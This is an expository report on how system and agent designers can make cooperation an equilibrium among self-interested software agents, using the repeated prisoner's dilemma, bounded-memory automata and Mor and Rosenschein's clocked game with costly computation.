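# Designing environments and agents that make cooperation the equilibrium among artificial agents

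## The prisoner's dilemma as a problem for designers

Cooperation among self-interested artificial agents is a problem in both computer science and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It arises when programs that work for different owners interact, such as trading programs, scheduling assistants, and software that gathers information or buys goods online. Often every owner would gain if all the programs helped one another, but each owner would gain a little more if its own program took the help and gave none. No single person wrote all the programs, so nobody can simply order them to help one another. People can, however, write the rules under which the programs interact, or write one of the programs, so that helping becomes the choice that benefits each owner most.

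The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this conflict. Its name comes from a story about two arrested suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an early experiment on the game in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

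### A single exchange

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mor and Rosenschein, 1995) gives a version of the dilemma that suits software better than the story of the two suspects. Two agents, A and B, are searching the Internet for articles on behalf of their owners. They meet, discover that they are looking for the same thing, and agree to send each other a packet of information at the same time. Sending a useful packet costs $2, sending an empty one costs $1, and receiving a useful one is worth $3.

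Sending a useful packet is cooperation and sending an empty one is defection. If both agents cooperate, each receives $3 of value and spends $2, for a gain of $1. If both defect, each spends $1 and receives nothing. An agent that defects on a cooperator receives $3 for an outlay of $1 and so gains $2, while the cooperator loses the $2 it spent. Game theorists label these four payoffs with letters:

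| A's move | B's move | A's payoff | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | useful | $2 | T, the temptation |
| useful | useful | $1 | R, the reward |
| empty | empty | −$1 | P, the punishment |
| useful | empty | −$2 | S, the sucker's payoff |

If B cooperates by sending a useful packet, A earns $2 by defecting (T) and $1 by cooperating (R). If B defects by sending an empty one, A loses $1 by defecting (P) and $2 by cooperating (S). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting leaves A $1 better off in both cases, so it is A's dominant choice, meaning that it beats every alternative whatever the others choose. B faces the same payoffs, so both agents defect and each loses $1, when each could have gained $1 if both had cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent language-model agents (programs that choose their actions by prompting a large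 language model) also consistently defect in single-round dilemmas of this kind.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short), which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain an extra dollar by defecting alone.

### Many exchanges with a known end

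The natural remedy is to repeat the game, because an agent that cheats today has something to lose if the agents will trade again tomorrow. But repetition does not help perfect reasoners who know how many rounds they will play.

If two agents know they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth, because no later round can reward or punish their choice. Both can work out that this will happen whatever they do in the ninth round, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. In the packet example, it leaves each agent $10 down after ten rounds instead of $10 up. Over a thousand rounds, the agents would still defect every time and lose more.

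The argument rests on strong assumptions. Each player must be rational, must know that the other is rational, must know that the other knows this, and so on. These beliefs must also survive odd circumstances, so that after eight rounds of mutual cooperation, A still expects B to defect in the ninth. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this among the least realistic parts of the argument. Flood and Dresher's own subjects did not behave as the argument predicts in a hundred-round game. John Nash, commenting on their draft, attributed this partly to people's inability to reason back through such a long game. Players with limited memory or reasoning can avoid the outcome that backward induction predicts, and much theory builds on this.

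A designer can also trigger backward induction by accident, because the players don't need to know the exact length of the game. A commonly known upper limit is enough, an observation the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Kavka (1983). For example, a platform might close each session at random but state in its documentation that no session will run past 1,000 exchanges. Agents that reach exchange 1,000 know it is the last, so they defect. Expecting this, they also defect at exchange 999, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. It also applies when two agents both know how many articles they have left to swap.

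### Many exchanges with an uncertain end

Cooperation becomes possible once no round is certain to be the last. In the usual model, the game continues after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, and otherwise stops. The players know δ but not which round will be the last. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or five rounds when δ is 0.8. The mathematics is the same if the game goes on forever and players value each round's payoff at δ times that of the round before.

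Players can now make their moves depend on the past. One way to do so is grim trigger, the strategy that cooperates until the other player fails to, then defects for ever. Suppose B plays it. If A cooperates throughout, A earns R now, R in the next round with probability δ, R in the round after that with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A defects now, A earns T once. From then on B defects, and the best A can do is to earn P in every further round. Cooperating is at least as good when

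R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A gains nothing by postponing its defection, because it faces the same comparison in every later round. So when δ meets the condition, two players using grim trigger are in a cooperative equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in every round, or nearly every round.

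For the packets, the threshold is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 1/3. Defecting gains an agent an extra $1 once and costs it $2 in every later round, because it then loses a dollar instead of gaining one. An average of half a further round cancels the gain, and a δ of 1/3 gives that average. Tewolde and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the gain from defecting is 1 and the later loss is only 1 per round, so the threshold rises to 1/2. They set δ at 0.8 in their main experiments, well above that threshold.

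A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous for winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Because tit-for-tat forgives, a player has a second way to exploit it, which is to defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then carry on as before. This earns T + δS over two rounds, while steady cooperation would earn R + δR, so the player gains nothing if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). This threshold is again 1/3 for the packets. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger, so tit-for-tat needs a longer expected future to sustain cooperation.

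Grim trigger and tit-for-tat also differ in whether a player would want to carry out the threat to retaliate. After a defection, two grim-trigger players defect forever, and neither can gain by stopping alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this makes grim trigger subgame perfect, meaning the strategies are best replies to each other at every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches. Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect, because if one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, they take turns retaliating, and the wronged player would usually do better to ignore the mistake.

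All these thresholds are sharp, so it is risky to design a system that operates close to one. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear about one another's defections. As the model's parameters change gradually, the set of players who can sustain cooperation drops suddenly from everyone to no one.

### Two designers

Mor and Rosenschein addressed their results to system designers and agent designers. A system designer sets the environment's rules and payoffs, how agents are matched, and what information they have. An agent designer chooses only one agent's strategy. The roles are separate because the rules must be public so that every programmer can work to them, while each programmer builds a strategy in private for a different client. A system designer who wants a certain kind of behaviour therefore has to give programmers an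 incentive to build agents that behave that way.

Much is in the system designer's hands:

- what moves cost and earn, including any fees, fines and subsidies
- how long an encounter lasts and how it ends
- who meets whom, and whether an agent may leave a partner
- what each agent can find out about the others' past behaviour
- whether agents can make agreements that someone will enforce.

Several of these directly affect the grim-trigger threshold. Suppose the network operator charges 50 cents for every empty packet. T falls to $1.50 and P to −$1.50, which lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/6. A charge of more than a dollar would remove the dilemma, since defecting would no longer be profitable even once. Either charge requires the operator to tell empty packets from useful ones, which may be the hard part in practice.

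An agent designer takes all of this as given and decides how one program behaves, including its first move, what it remembers, how it answers a defection and when it forgives. This is less power, but it can still affect what the opponent's designer should do. If B's designer uses grim trigger and δ is above the threshold, the best reply available to A's designer is a program that cooperates. Mor and Rosenschein accordingly wrote of a strategy that "will impose cooperation on his agent's opponent". But A's designer may still send a defector if they have never heard of grim trigger or doubt that B is playing it.

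A system can also turn out badly even when every agent designer does good work. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse of the two parts. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. Each payoff is therefore always within 4 points of the service's quality, which is what the public cares about. If both agents choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. The other then has reason to go to 5, and the undercutting continues until both reach 0, the only equilibrium. The bonus is a feature of the environment, so the system designer has to deal with it.

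### Three goals

"Making cooperation the equilibrium" can mean three things, given here from weakest to strongest. Cooperation may be one of several equilibria, in which case agents cooperate if they expect each other to. It may be the only equilibrium, in which case they cooperate if they reach an equilibrium at all. Or it may be a dominant choice, in which case cooperating is best for each agent whatever the others do.

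A single exchange of packets is enough to show the difference. Suppose an outside sponsor promises a bonus of $1.50, under one of three rules:

| The sponsor's promise | A's best move | B's best move | Cooperation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to each agent if both packets are useful | useful, if B's will be | useful, if A's will be | one equilibrium among several |
| $1.50 to A for any useful packet; $1.50 to B if both are useful | useful, whatever B does | useful, if A's will be | the only equilibrium |
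| $1.50 to each agent for any useful packet | useful, whatever B does | useful, whatever A does | a dominant choice |

Under the first rule, two agents that expect empty packets will go on sending them, since a lone cooperator still loses $2. An agent should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to send a useful packet. The second rule works only if B knows A's payoffs and trusts A to act on them. Only the third rule works on agents that know nothing about each other. When both agents cooperate, the sponsor pays out $3 under all three rules. The rules differ only in what the sponsor promises an agent that cooperates alone, and under the third rule sensible agents never collect that payment. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives a general theory of how an outside party that cannot change a game's rules can still influence play by credibly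 promising payments, some of which it may never have to make. The theory assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

Repetition by itself achieves only the first of the three goals. The general results about repeated games are called folk theorems because game theorists knew them before anyone published them. Roughly, they show that if δ is high enough, any division of payoffs the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome, provided each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it. Full cooperation in the packet game qualifies, but so do many other outcomes. If A sends a useful packet every round and B does so only every other round, A loses 50 cents a round on average and B gains $1.50. Both still do better than under permanent defection, where each loses a dollar a round, so when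 δ is close to 1 the threat of permanent defection sustains this arrangement too, even though it is unfair to A.

Permanent defection is an equilibrium however high δ is, because an agent that expects only empty packets gains nothing by sending useful ones. Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that extends the folk-theorem argument from repetition to reputation systems, mediators and contracts. They also caution that, although cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these, universal defection remains one.

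How much this matters depends on how far δ lies above the threshold. Suppose an agent designer is choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection, and believes the other side has chosen one of the same two. In the packet example, when δ is exactly 1/3, grim trigger is worth fielding only if the other side is certain to field it too. When δ is 1/2, the chance that the other side fields it must be better than one in two, and when δ is 0.8, better than one in eight. A system designer who raises δ well past the threshold does not remove the bad equilibrium, but the agents then need far less trust in each other to avoid it.

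## The case for relying on limited memory

Backward induction fails if the players don't know when the game will end, but it also fails if they cannot carry out the reasoning. Nash gave this second reason as part of his explanation for Flood and Dresher's results. Both subjects cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds and both defected in only 14, although they knew when the game would end. Nash agreed that permanent defection was the only true equilibrium, but he pointed out that a pair of grim-trigger strategies was "very nearly at equilibrium".

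In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates against grim trigger earns 300. The best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302, so cooperation is nearly an equilibrium. Backward induction starts from those two extra points, but a player can collect them only by knowing which round is the last, and that requires enough memory to keep count.

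### Players as small machines

Game theorists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a simple theoretical computer. It has a fixed number of states, which is called its size, and starts in one of them. Each state specifies a move and a rule for choosing the next state based on what the other player just did. The current state is the automaton's only record of the past, so it responds the same way from then on after any two histories that leave it in the same state.

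Grim trigger needs two states, which Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, names "friendly" and "punishment":

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly (start) | cooperate | friendly | punishment |
| punishment | defect | punishment | punishment |

Tit-for-tat differs from grim trigger only in that it returns from the punishment state to the friendly state when the other player cooperates. Strategies that always cooperate or always defect need one state each.

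Limiting players to small automata rules out nearly every strategy. A full strategy gives a move for every possible history, so a game of N rounds has 2^(2^N − 1) strategies (Halpern 2008, *Computer Science and Game Theory*). For 100 rounds, according to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, that number has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

### Counting to the last round

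Small automata cannot play the strategy that earns 302, which is to cooperate for N − 1 rounds and then defect. As long as an automaton cooperates with grim trigger, grim trigger cooperates too, so the automaton's next state depends only on its current one. If it is in the same state in rounds 10 and 20, it will repeat between rounds 20 and 30 what it did between rounds 10 and 20, and so on, and it will never defect. To defect for the first time in round N, it must therefore be in a different state in every round, which takes N states.

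An automaton with m states, where m is less than N, has to defect by round m or not at all. If it waits until round m, it earns R in the first m − 1 rounds, T in round m, and P in the N − m rounds that remain. Steady cooperation would have earned R in all N rounds. The gain from defecting is therefore

T − R − (N − m)(R − P).

Defecting earlier only adds rounds of punishment. With 100 rounds and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

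| States (m) | Latest possible first defection | Gain over steady cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | round 100 | 2 |
| 99 | round 99 | 0 |
| 98 | round 98 | −2 |
| 50 | round 50 | −98 |
| 10 | round 10 | −178 |

If both automata have at most 99 states, two grim triggers are a cooperative equilibrium, even though both players know when the game ends.

Only one player needs to be unable to count the rounds. Suppose A has 50 states and B has no limit. B cooperates for 99 rounds, defects in the last and earns 302. A would gain by defecting one round earlier, but it cannot count to that round. Its best option is to keep playing grim trigger and earn 297, so the unravelling stops after one step.

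Randomness does not help A much. An automaton that switches to defection with a 1% chance in each round needs only two states to track time roughly. But against this B, A gains by defecting only if it starts in one of the last three rounds, and then it gains at most three points. If it starts much earlier, it loses far more than that.

The weakness of this argument is that a program needs little memory to have many states. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so seven bits are enough to count 100 rounds and 20 bits are enough to count a million. Almost any real program has that much memory, so limited memory would have to produce cooperation even among programs that can count the rounds. In *Evolution in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nachbar makes a similar criticism of Axelrod's well-known simulation, attributing its cooperation to restrictions on the strategies that could enter.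 In Nachbar's own simulations of the finite game, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but exploiters eventually wiped it out.

### Machines large enough to count

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that limiting the memory of players modeled as finite automata can sustain cooperation. For any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds N is large enough and both automata have between N^(1/k) and N^k states, then some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation.

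In a game of a million rounds, for example, k = 2 covers automata with between a thousand and a trillion states, and the average is above 2.5. With k = 4, the range is wider and the average is above 2.75. But the theorem applies to games that are long enough and gives no minimum length, so a million rounds may be too few for either value of k.

An automaton with a trillion states has a million times as many as it needs to count the rounds. The players still cooperate because the equilibrium requires them to begin with a string of moves, which Rubinstein calls "a password to heaven", and following it uses up the states they would need to find the right moment to defect.

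A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two automata play 1,000 rounds. Each begins by playing a password that its owner drew at random from 1,000 possibilities. From then on they cooperate, except that once every 100 rounds each must play the other's password back. If either gets it wrong, the other defects for the rest of the game. An automaton must be ready for any of the 1,000 passwords and, for each one, track its place in the 100-round cycle. That takes about 100,000 states. Suppose each automaton has exactly that many.

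Now suppose A's designer wants to defect in round 1,000. After any given password, the automaton would need about 1,000 states to count to the end, instead of the 100 it needs to keep its place in the cycle. To free the other 900, the designer must give up the ability to answer nine other passwords. In 1,000 games, the change would gain two points in one game, but in nine others the automaton would fail at the first repetition and lose about two points a round for some 900 rounds, so the designer does better without it. The average payoff comes close to R without reaching it because the players do not always cooperate while they exchange passwords.

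Proving an exact equilibrium takes more care, but the example shows why the number of states can be far larger than the number of rounds. The password can be made more demanding for larger machines, up to a point.

In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis worked out how limited the automata's memory must be for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Halpern reports that in a game of N rounds, if both automata have at least 2^(N−1) states, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, because machines of that size can compute best responses. If at least one player has fewer than 2^(cN) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), then in a long enough game some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff above 3 − ε.

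These numbers are much smaller when expressed in bits. For an average above 2.9, ε is 0.1 and c is 1/132, so it is enough if one player has less than one bit of memory for every 132 rounds. A program with a megabyte of working memory has eight million bits, so it falls below that limit only if the game lasts more than about a billion rounds. If both programs have a megabyte, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in any game of up to about eight million rounds. Between those two lengths, the results do not settle whether an average above 2.9 is possible.

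Other models of limited players give similar results. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, cite a result by Lacote in which a strategy's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Players can sustain cooperation in a finite game if and only if this complexity is substantially smaller than the number of rounds for one of them. Béal (2010), in *Perceptron versus Automaton in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, matched an automaton against a perceptron, a simple unit that weights its inputs and compares their total with a threshold. Cooperation in almost every round was again an equilibrium outcome if the machines' complexity met a certain condition.

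Limited memory also allows equilibria without cooperation, though. Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) shows this for two-player games in which one machine's size grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs spread to cover every feasible division that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. As in the folk theorem, the equilibria include unfair outcomes and permanent defection. A memory limit therefore achieves only the weakest of the three goals, making cooperation one equilibrium among many.

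### When memory has a price

In Neyman's model, memory is limited, but a player loses nothing by using all of it. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked what happens if owners pay a tiny fee in every round for each state their machine has, even those it doesn't use. The game is repeated forever, and owners prefer the machine with the higher average payoff or, if two machines earn the same, the one with fewer states.

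Even this tiny fee destroys the grim-trigger equilibrium. When two grim triggers play each other, neither ever enters its punishment state, so each owner can save by deleting it. The remaining machine cooperates unconditionally, and the other owner's best reply is to always defect.

Rubinstein proved that no other pair of machines can sustain mutual cooperation either, if owners may replace their machines during the game. Play between two finite machines eventually settles into a repeating cycle, and owners will drop any state that the cycle does not use. Within the cycle, both machines must also change their moves at the same time, because a state that only waits while the other machine changes its move is redundant. The moves in the cycle therefore either always match or are always opposite. Rubinstein then ruled out matching moves except for permanent defection, so the only other possibility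 is taking turns, with A defecting on B for a while and then B on A. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, strict alternation earns each player 2 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Taking turns survives the fee because the threat behind it needs no extra states. If its partner refuses to give, a player stays in the state in which it takes.

Cooperation can return if owners choose their machines once and keep them. Rubinstein describes a two-state machine from his later work with Dilip Abreu. It starts by defecting and begins to cooperate only once the other player has defected too. If the other player defects after that, the machine returns to its starting state. Two of these machines defect once and then cooperate forever. Neither owner can delete the punishment state, because the machine also uses it for its first move.

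This equilibrium depends on the payoffs. Permanent defection against such a machine earns P and T in turn, an average of 2.5 when the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If T is 5, the average rises to 3, the same as for cooperation. The equilibrium then fails because permanent defection needs only one state. Cooperation can also survive if owners may choose among machines at random and the payoff penalty for memory is small enough.

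System designers should be careful about penalizing agents for memory. Such a penalty discourages agents from keeping the ability to retaliate, which they rarely use when all goes well but which makes cooperation worthwhile for the others.

### Noise

Mor and Rosenschein had a different objection to automata. They argued that cooperation in these models usually depends on "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that following it takes all its power, and that any noise will make the pattern collapse.

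In the password example, if a packet gets lost while A is repeating B's password, B cannot tell the accident from a wrong answer, so it defects for the rest of the game. A game of 1,000 rounds has about a 37% chance of finishing without an accident if one round in a thousand goes wrong, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance if one in a hundred does. B could forgive near misses, but then A could store the password less exactly and use the spare states to count rounds.

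The objection seems to have drawn no direct reply. Neyman comes closest when he suggests that his equilibrium probably survives if the machines randomise. But randomising on purpose differs from losing messages on a network.

Small machines can handle noise. Rubinstein and Abreu's two-state machine, for example, recovers from a single mistake. If A defects by accident, B returns to its opening defection. A responds by doing the same, and after one round of mutual defection both cooperate again. But such a simple strategy leaves the rest of a program's memory free, so a program with enough states can still count to the last round. The noise objection is therefore strongest against the large machines in Neyman's theorem, which are the ones that matter for software.

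### Doubt instead of limited memory

A rival explanation of cooperation in finite games does not require limited memory. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson let the players reason perfectly but made them slightly unsure about each other. One player might have different options or motives from those the other expects, or might follow a fixed rule.

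Even a small chance that the other agent will cooperate can make cooperation worth trying. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that B is committed to grim trigger, and fears that B will otherwise defect in every round. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and k rounds remain. If A plays grim trigger instead of permanent defection, it loses one point against a defector, because it cooperates in the first round. Against a B that plays grim trigger, it gains 2k − 4 points. Grim trigger is the better choice for A if 0.01 × (2k − 4) is more than 0.99, which is true when at least 52 rounds remain.

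This doubt gives an ordinary B a reason to act as though it were committed to grim trigger, because if B defects early, A learns that it isn't committed and stops cooperating. Both players can then cooperate until near the end. The number of rounds left when cooperation stops depends on how strong the doubt is, not on how long the game lasts, so a long game is mostly cooperative. This fits Nash's guess that Flood and Dresher's players would show "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

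Neyman presented his theorem as an alternative that keeps complete information. For a software designer, though, relying on agents' doubt about their opponents has the advantage of working with any amount of memory. A platform could create this doubt by running a few agents of its own that always play grim trigger, and announcing how many there are but not which ones. Conversely, a rule that made every agent's source code public would remove the doubt and the cooperation that rests on it. What agents think their opponents might be also matters, because different beliefs can sustain different outcomes, including unfair ones.

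### Long games and hidden endings

A designer who wants to rely on limited memory has to make the game long relative to what the agents can store. One long relationship is better for this than many short ones, but length alone does little to stop agents from counting rounds, because each extra bit of memory doubles how far they can count. Capping memory is more direct, and even a tight cap leaves agents able to retaliate, because grim trigger needs only one bit. The cap has to cover everything an agent can consult. If messages carry a round number, or if an agent can read a clock or keep a log elsewhere, it can find the last round without using its own memory.

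Hiding the game's length is usually easier than limiting an agent's memory. Counting rounds doesn't help an agent with unlimited memory if it doesn't know when the game will end. A continuation probability of 0.99 keeps the average length at Flood and Dresher's 100 rounds, and it is far above the 1/2 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

This works only if the chance of stopping stays steady. If sessions always end between rounds 90 and 110, agents that keep records will learn the upper limit even if the platform never publishes it, and backward induction can start from there. Sometimes the designer cannot hide the end, as when two agents know how many articles they have left to swap. Cooperation then has to rest on something else, such as the computing time an agent uses to keep count.

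## The case for relying on the cost of computing time

A program needs only seven bits of memory to count 100 rounds, but it also needs time, because in every round it has to update a number and check whether it has reached the end. Mor and Rosenschein designed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which that time costs money. They argued that even a weak limit on how fast agents compute makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

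### A game against the clock

In an ordinary repeated game, each round lasts until both players have moved. Mor and Rosenschein's game lasts for N ticks of a clock, and both agents learn N at the start. An agent can cooperate or defect at each tick, and if it has not chosen in time, it waits by default. If either agent waits, they exchange nothing in that tick. A's payoffs are:

| A's move | B cooperates | B defects | B waits |
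|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | R | S | 0 |
| defect | T | P | 0 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | H |

H is the payoff when both wait. If H were zero, two agents that waited forever would be in equilibrium, so Mor and Rosenschein suggest making it slightly negative.

They call a player complexity-bounded if each comparison it makes takes at least one tick. Checking whether its partner cooperated is one comparison, and checking whether this is the last tick is another. An agent can make one comparison and still move in the same tick, but a second comparison makes it miss a tick. Grim trigger needs only one, because it checks only the partner's last move.

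The limit is mild. A complexity-bounded agent can still play any strategy that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, can carry out (Theorem 2 in the paper), though it may take longer.

Without the limit, the clock makes no difference as long as P is positive and H is negative (Theorem 1). Defecting then yields a higher payoff than waiting whatever B does, so perfect reasoners never wait. They therefore play an ordinary game of N rounds, and backward induction leads them to defect in every round.

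### Why checking the clock costs more than it gains

Theorem 4 is the paper's main result. If R is positive, the game has a cooperative equilibrium in which both agents play grim trigger and treat a wait as a defection. Each makes one comparison per tick, never waits, and earns NR.

To do better, A would have to defect in the last tick, because defecting earlier brings punishment for the rest of the game. Its designer didn't know N when writing the program, so the program cannot list N − 1 cooperative moves followed by a defection. It has to keep a counter and compare it with N. Because A also has to check B's move, the extra comparison makes it miss a tick. B then defects from the next tick on.

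A's best option is to put off the comparison until tick N − 1. It then earns R in each of the first N − 2 ticks, nothing in tick N − 1, and P in the last tick. Mor and Rosenschein write this total as

(N − 1)R + (P − R).

A's total falls short of NR by 2R − P, which is positive because R is positive and greater than P. With 100 ticks and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A earns 295 instead of 300. In the ordinary 100-round game, A would have earned 302 by defecting in the last round.

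The calculation favors A, because A could not identify tick N − 1 as the time to check without already counting ticks. The proof also requires a game of more than two ticks, because a program that always defects needs no counter. Against grim trigger with these payoffs, such a program scores 5 in a one-tick game, compared with 3 for cooperating. It scores the same as a cooperator in a two-tick game and less in any longer game.

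### Packets and the option to send nothing

Adding the same amount to every payoff changes the incentives in this game, unlike in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because waiting always earns zero when the other agent moves. Theorem 4 therefore requires R to be positive, since a missed tick hurts A only if cooperating would have earned a positive payoff.

The packet payoffs meet that condition because R is $1, but they fall outside Theorem 1 because P is −$1. An agent that faces a defector loses $1 if it sends an empty packet and nothing if it sends no packet. After checking its counter in a 100-tick game, A would therefore send nothing in the last tick and finish with $98, not the $97 that the formula gives. That is still less than the $100 from cooperating, but grim trigger's punishment is only half as severe, because each tick of it costs A $1 instead of $2.

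The negative P also means that perfect reasoners can cooperate. Backward induction relies on the last round having only one equilibrium, and with these payoffs it has several. In one, A sends an empty packet while B waits, and both get zero. In another, each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to send an empty packet or wait. If H is −$1, each loses 50 cents on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

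Two perfect reasoners can use this difference as a threat. They agree to cooperate until three ticks remain, then switch to the equilibrium that pays zero. If either cheats before then, both toss coins for the rest of the game. Cheating in the last cooperative tick gains $1 but then loses $1.50, so neither cheats. The packet example therefore has a nearly cooperative equilibrium even without a limit on computing. If a sponsor paid each agent more than $1 for every completed exchange, P would become positive and this equilibrium would disappear.

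### Two conditions behind the theorem

Mor and Rosenschein add two conditions, and the theorem depends on both.

One requirement is that either memory or the time spent designing the agent is finite. Otherwise a designer could write a separate strategy for every possible N, and the agent could jump to the right one when the game began.

Even a finite program can use this trick if N is not too large. Suppose the program is a list of 1,000 steps. Every step except the last tells the agent to cooperate if its partner did and move to the next step, and the last tells it to defect. In a game of N ticks, the agent starts at the Nth step from the end, so it defects in the last tick without consulting a counter. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a platform whose sessions never exceed 1,000 ticks.

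The other condition measures comparisons in one-bit operations and limits an agent to fewer than log₂ N operations per tick, or at most nine in a game of 1,000 ticks and nineteen in a game of a million. Checking a partner's move takes one operation. Checking a counter against N takes about log₂ N, one for each binary digit, so an agent cannot finish within a tick. Without this condition, each check would count as a single comparison, and A could check its counter instead of its partner.

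### Counting without looking

The proof assumes that A keeps monitoring B while counting. But if B plays grim trigger, it never defects first, so A learns nothing by monitoring it. A could cooperate without monitoring B and spend all its operations on counting. Mor and Rosenschein do not discuss this strategy, and the test of it that follows is original to this report.

Suppose the game lasts a million ticks and A can perform only one bit operation per tick. A divides the game into 31,250 blocks of 32 ticks and stores the number of blocks left in a 15-bit counter. It cooperates throughout each block while it works on the counter one bit at a time. Subtracting one takes at most 15 operations, and checking for zero takes at most another 15. In the last block, A finds by the 30th tick that the counter is at zero, so it defects in the 32nd, which is tick 1,000,000.

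A never misses a tick, so B gets no warning, and A earns T − R more than it would by cooperating throughout. If writing a bit also takes a tick, blocks of 64 ticks are long enough. So two grim triggers are not an equilibrium in this game, even though the game meets the paper's conditions. The theorem still holds if an agent must wait for an unfinished calculation, which may be what Mor and Rosenschein meant. But real programs can easily send a routine reply while a longer calculation continues.

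Faster agents can keep a counter and still monitor their partners. An ordinary binary counter reads fewer than two bits per step on average, according to a summary of known designs in *Improved Methods For Generating Quasi-Gray Codes* (Jansens, 2010), but it occasionally has to read all of them. *Optimal Quasi-Gray Codes* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2017) describes n-bit counters that never read more than 6 + log n bits or change more than two per step. A counter like this that can reach a million reads about ten bits per step, so an agent with nineteen operations per tick could update it and still check its partner's move.

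If agent A is too slow to both count ticks and watch B's moves, counting is risky. In a game of 100 ticks with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, counting earns A two points more than grim trigger would if B plays grim trigger, but 98 points less if B always defects. Counting is worthwhile only if A is more than 98% sure that B plays grim trigger. In a game of a million ticks, the chance that B always defects must be below two in a million.

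A platform could use this by running a few agents that always defect. If they made up 3% of the partners in a 100-tick game, blind counting would no longer be worthwhile, while an agent playing grim trigger would lose only one point to each defector it met. This works only if agents have no operations to spare after monitoring. An agent with a second processor, or one that can read a clock, could count and monitor at once.

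### Slow replies as a warning

If computing takes time, an agent can learn something from how long its partner takes to reply. By Theorem 3, an agent playing a cooperative strategy will wait or defect only if its partner did so first. This is because Mor and Rosenschein require a cooperative equilibrium to give both agents the payoff R in every tick, so neither agent can wait in equilibrium. As long as its partner has cooperated, the agent cannot distinguish that partner from an equilibrium partner, so it has to treat them the same way.

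Suppose B misses a tick even though A has always cooperated. B cannot be playing a cooperative strategy and must be calculating something that cooperation doesn't require. Mor and Rosenschein conclude that an opponent who spends too long on computations "is probably planning to defect". They add that this lets an agent control its opponent's strategy, since an opponent that expects punishment for a delay has a reason not to calculate.

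The theorem shows only that B has left the cooperative equilibrium, not that it will defect. The chance that a late agent is planning to defect depends on how often honest agents are late. Suppose one agent in twenty is planning to defect and always misses a particular deadline as a result. If honest agents miss it 1% of the time, there is an 84% chance that a late agent is planning to defect. If they miss it 10% of the time, because of network delays or because they are checking the quality of what they send, the chance falls to 34%.

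Under grim trigger, an agent punishes a single late packet forever, whatever these odds are, so this equilibrium is as vulnerable to noise as the automata that Mor and Rosenschein criticised for this.

Differences in hardware cause more trouble. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) gives an example in which one player's computer performs a million operations per second and the other's performs a trillion. If a tick is just long enough for the slower computer to perform one operation, the faster one can perform a million. The slower agent will look suspicious whenever it does any extra computation. The faster one can plan a defection and still reply on time, and the blind counter is never late either.

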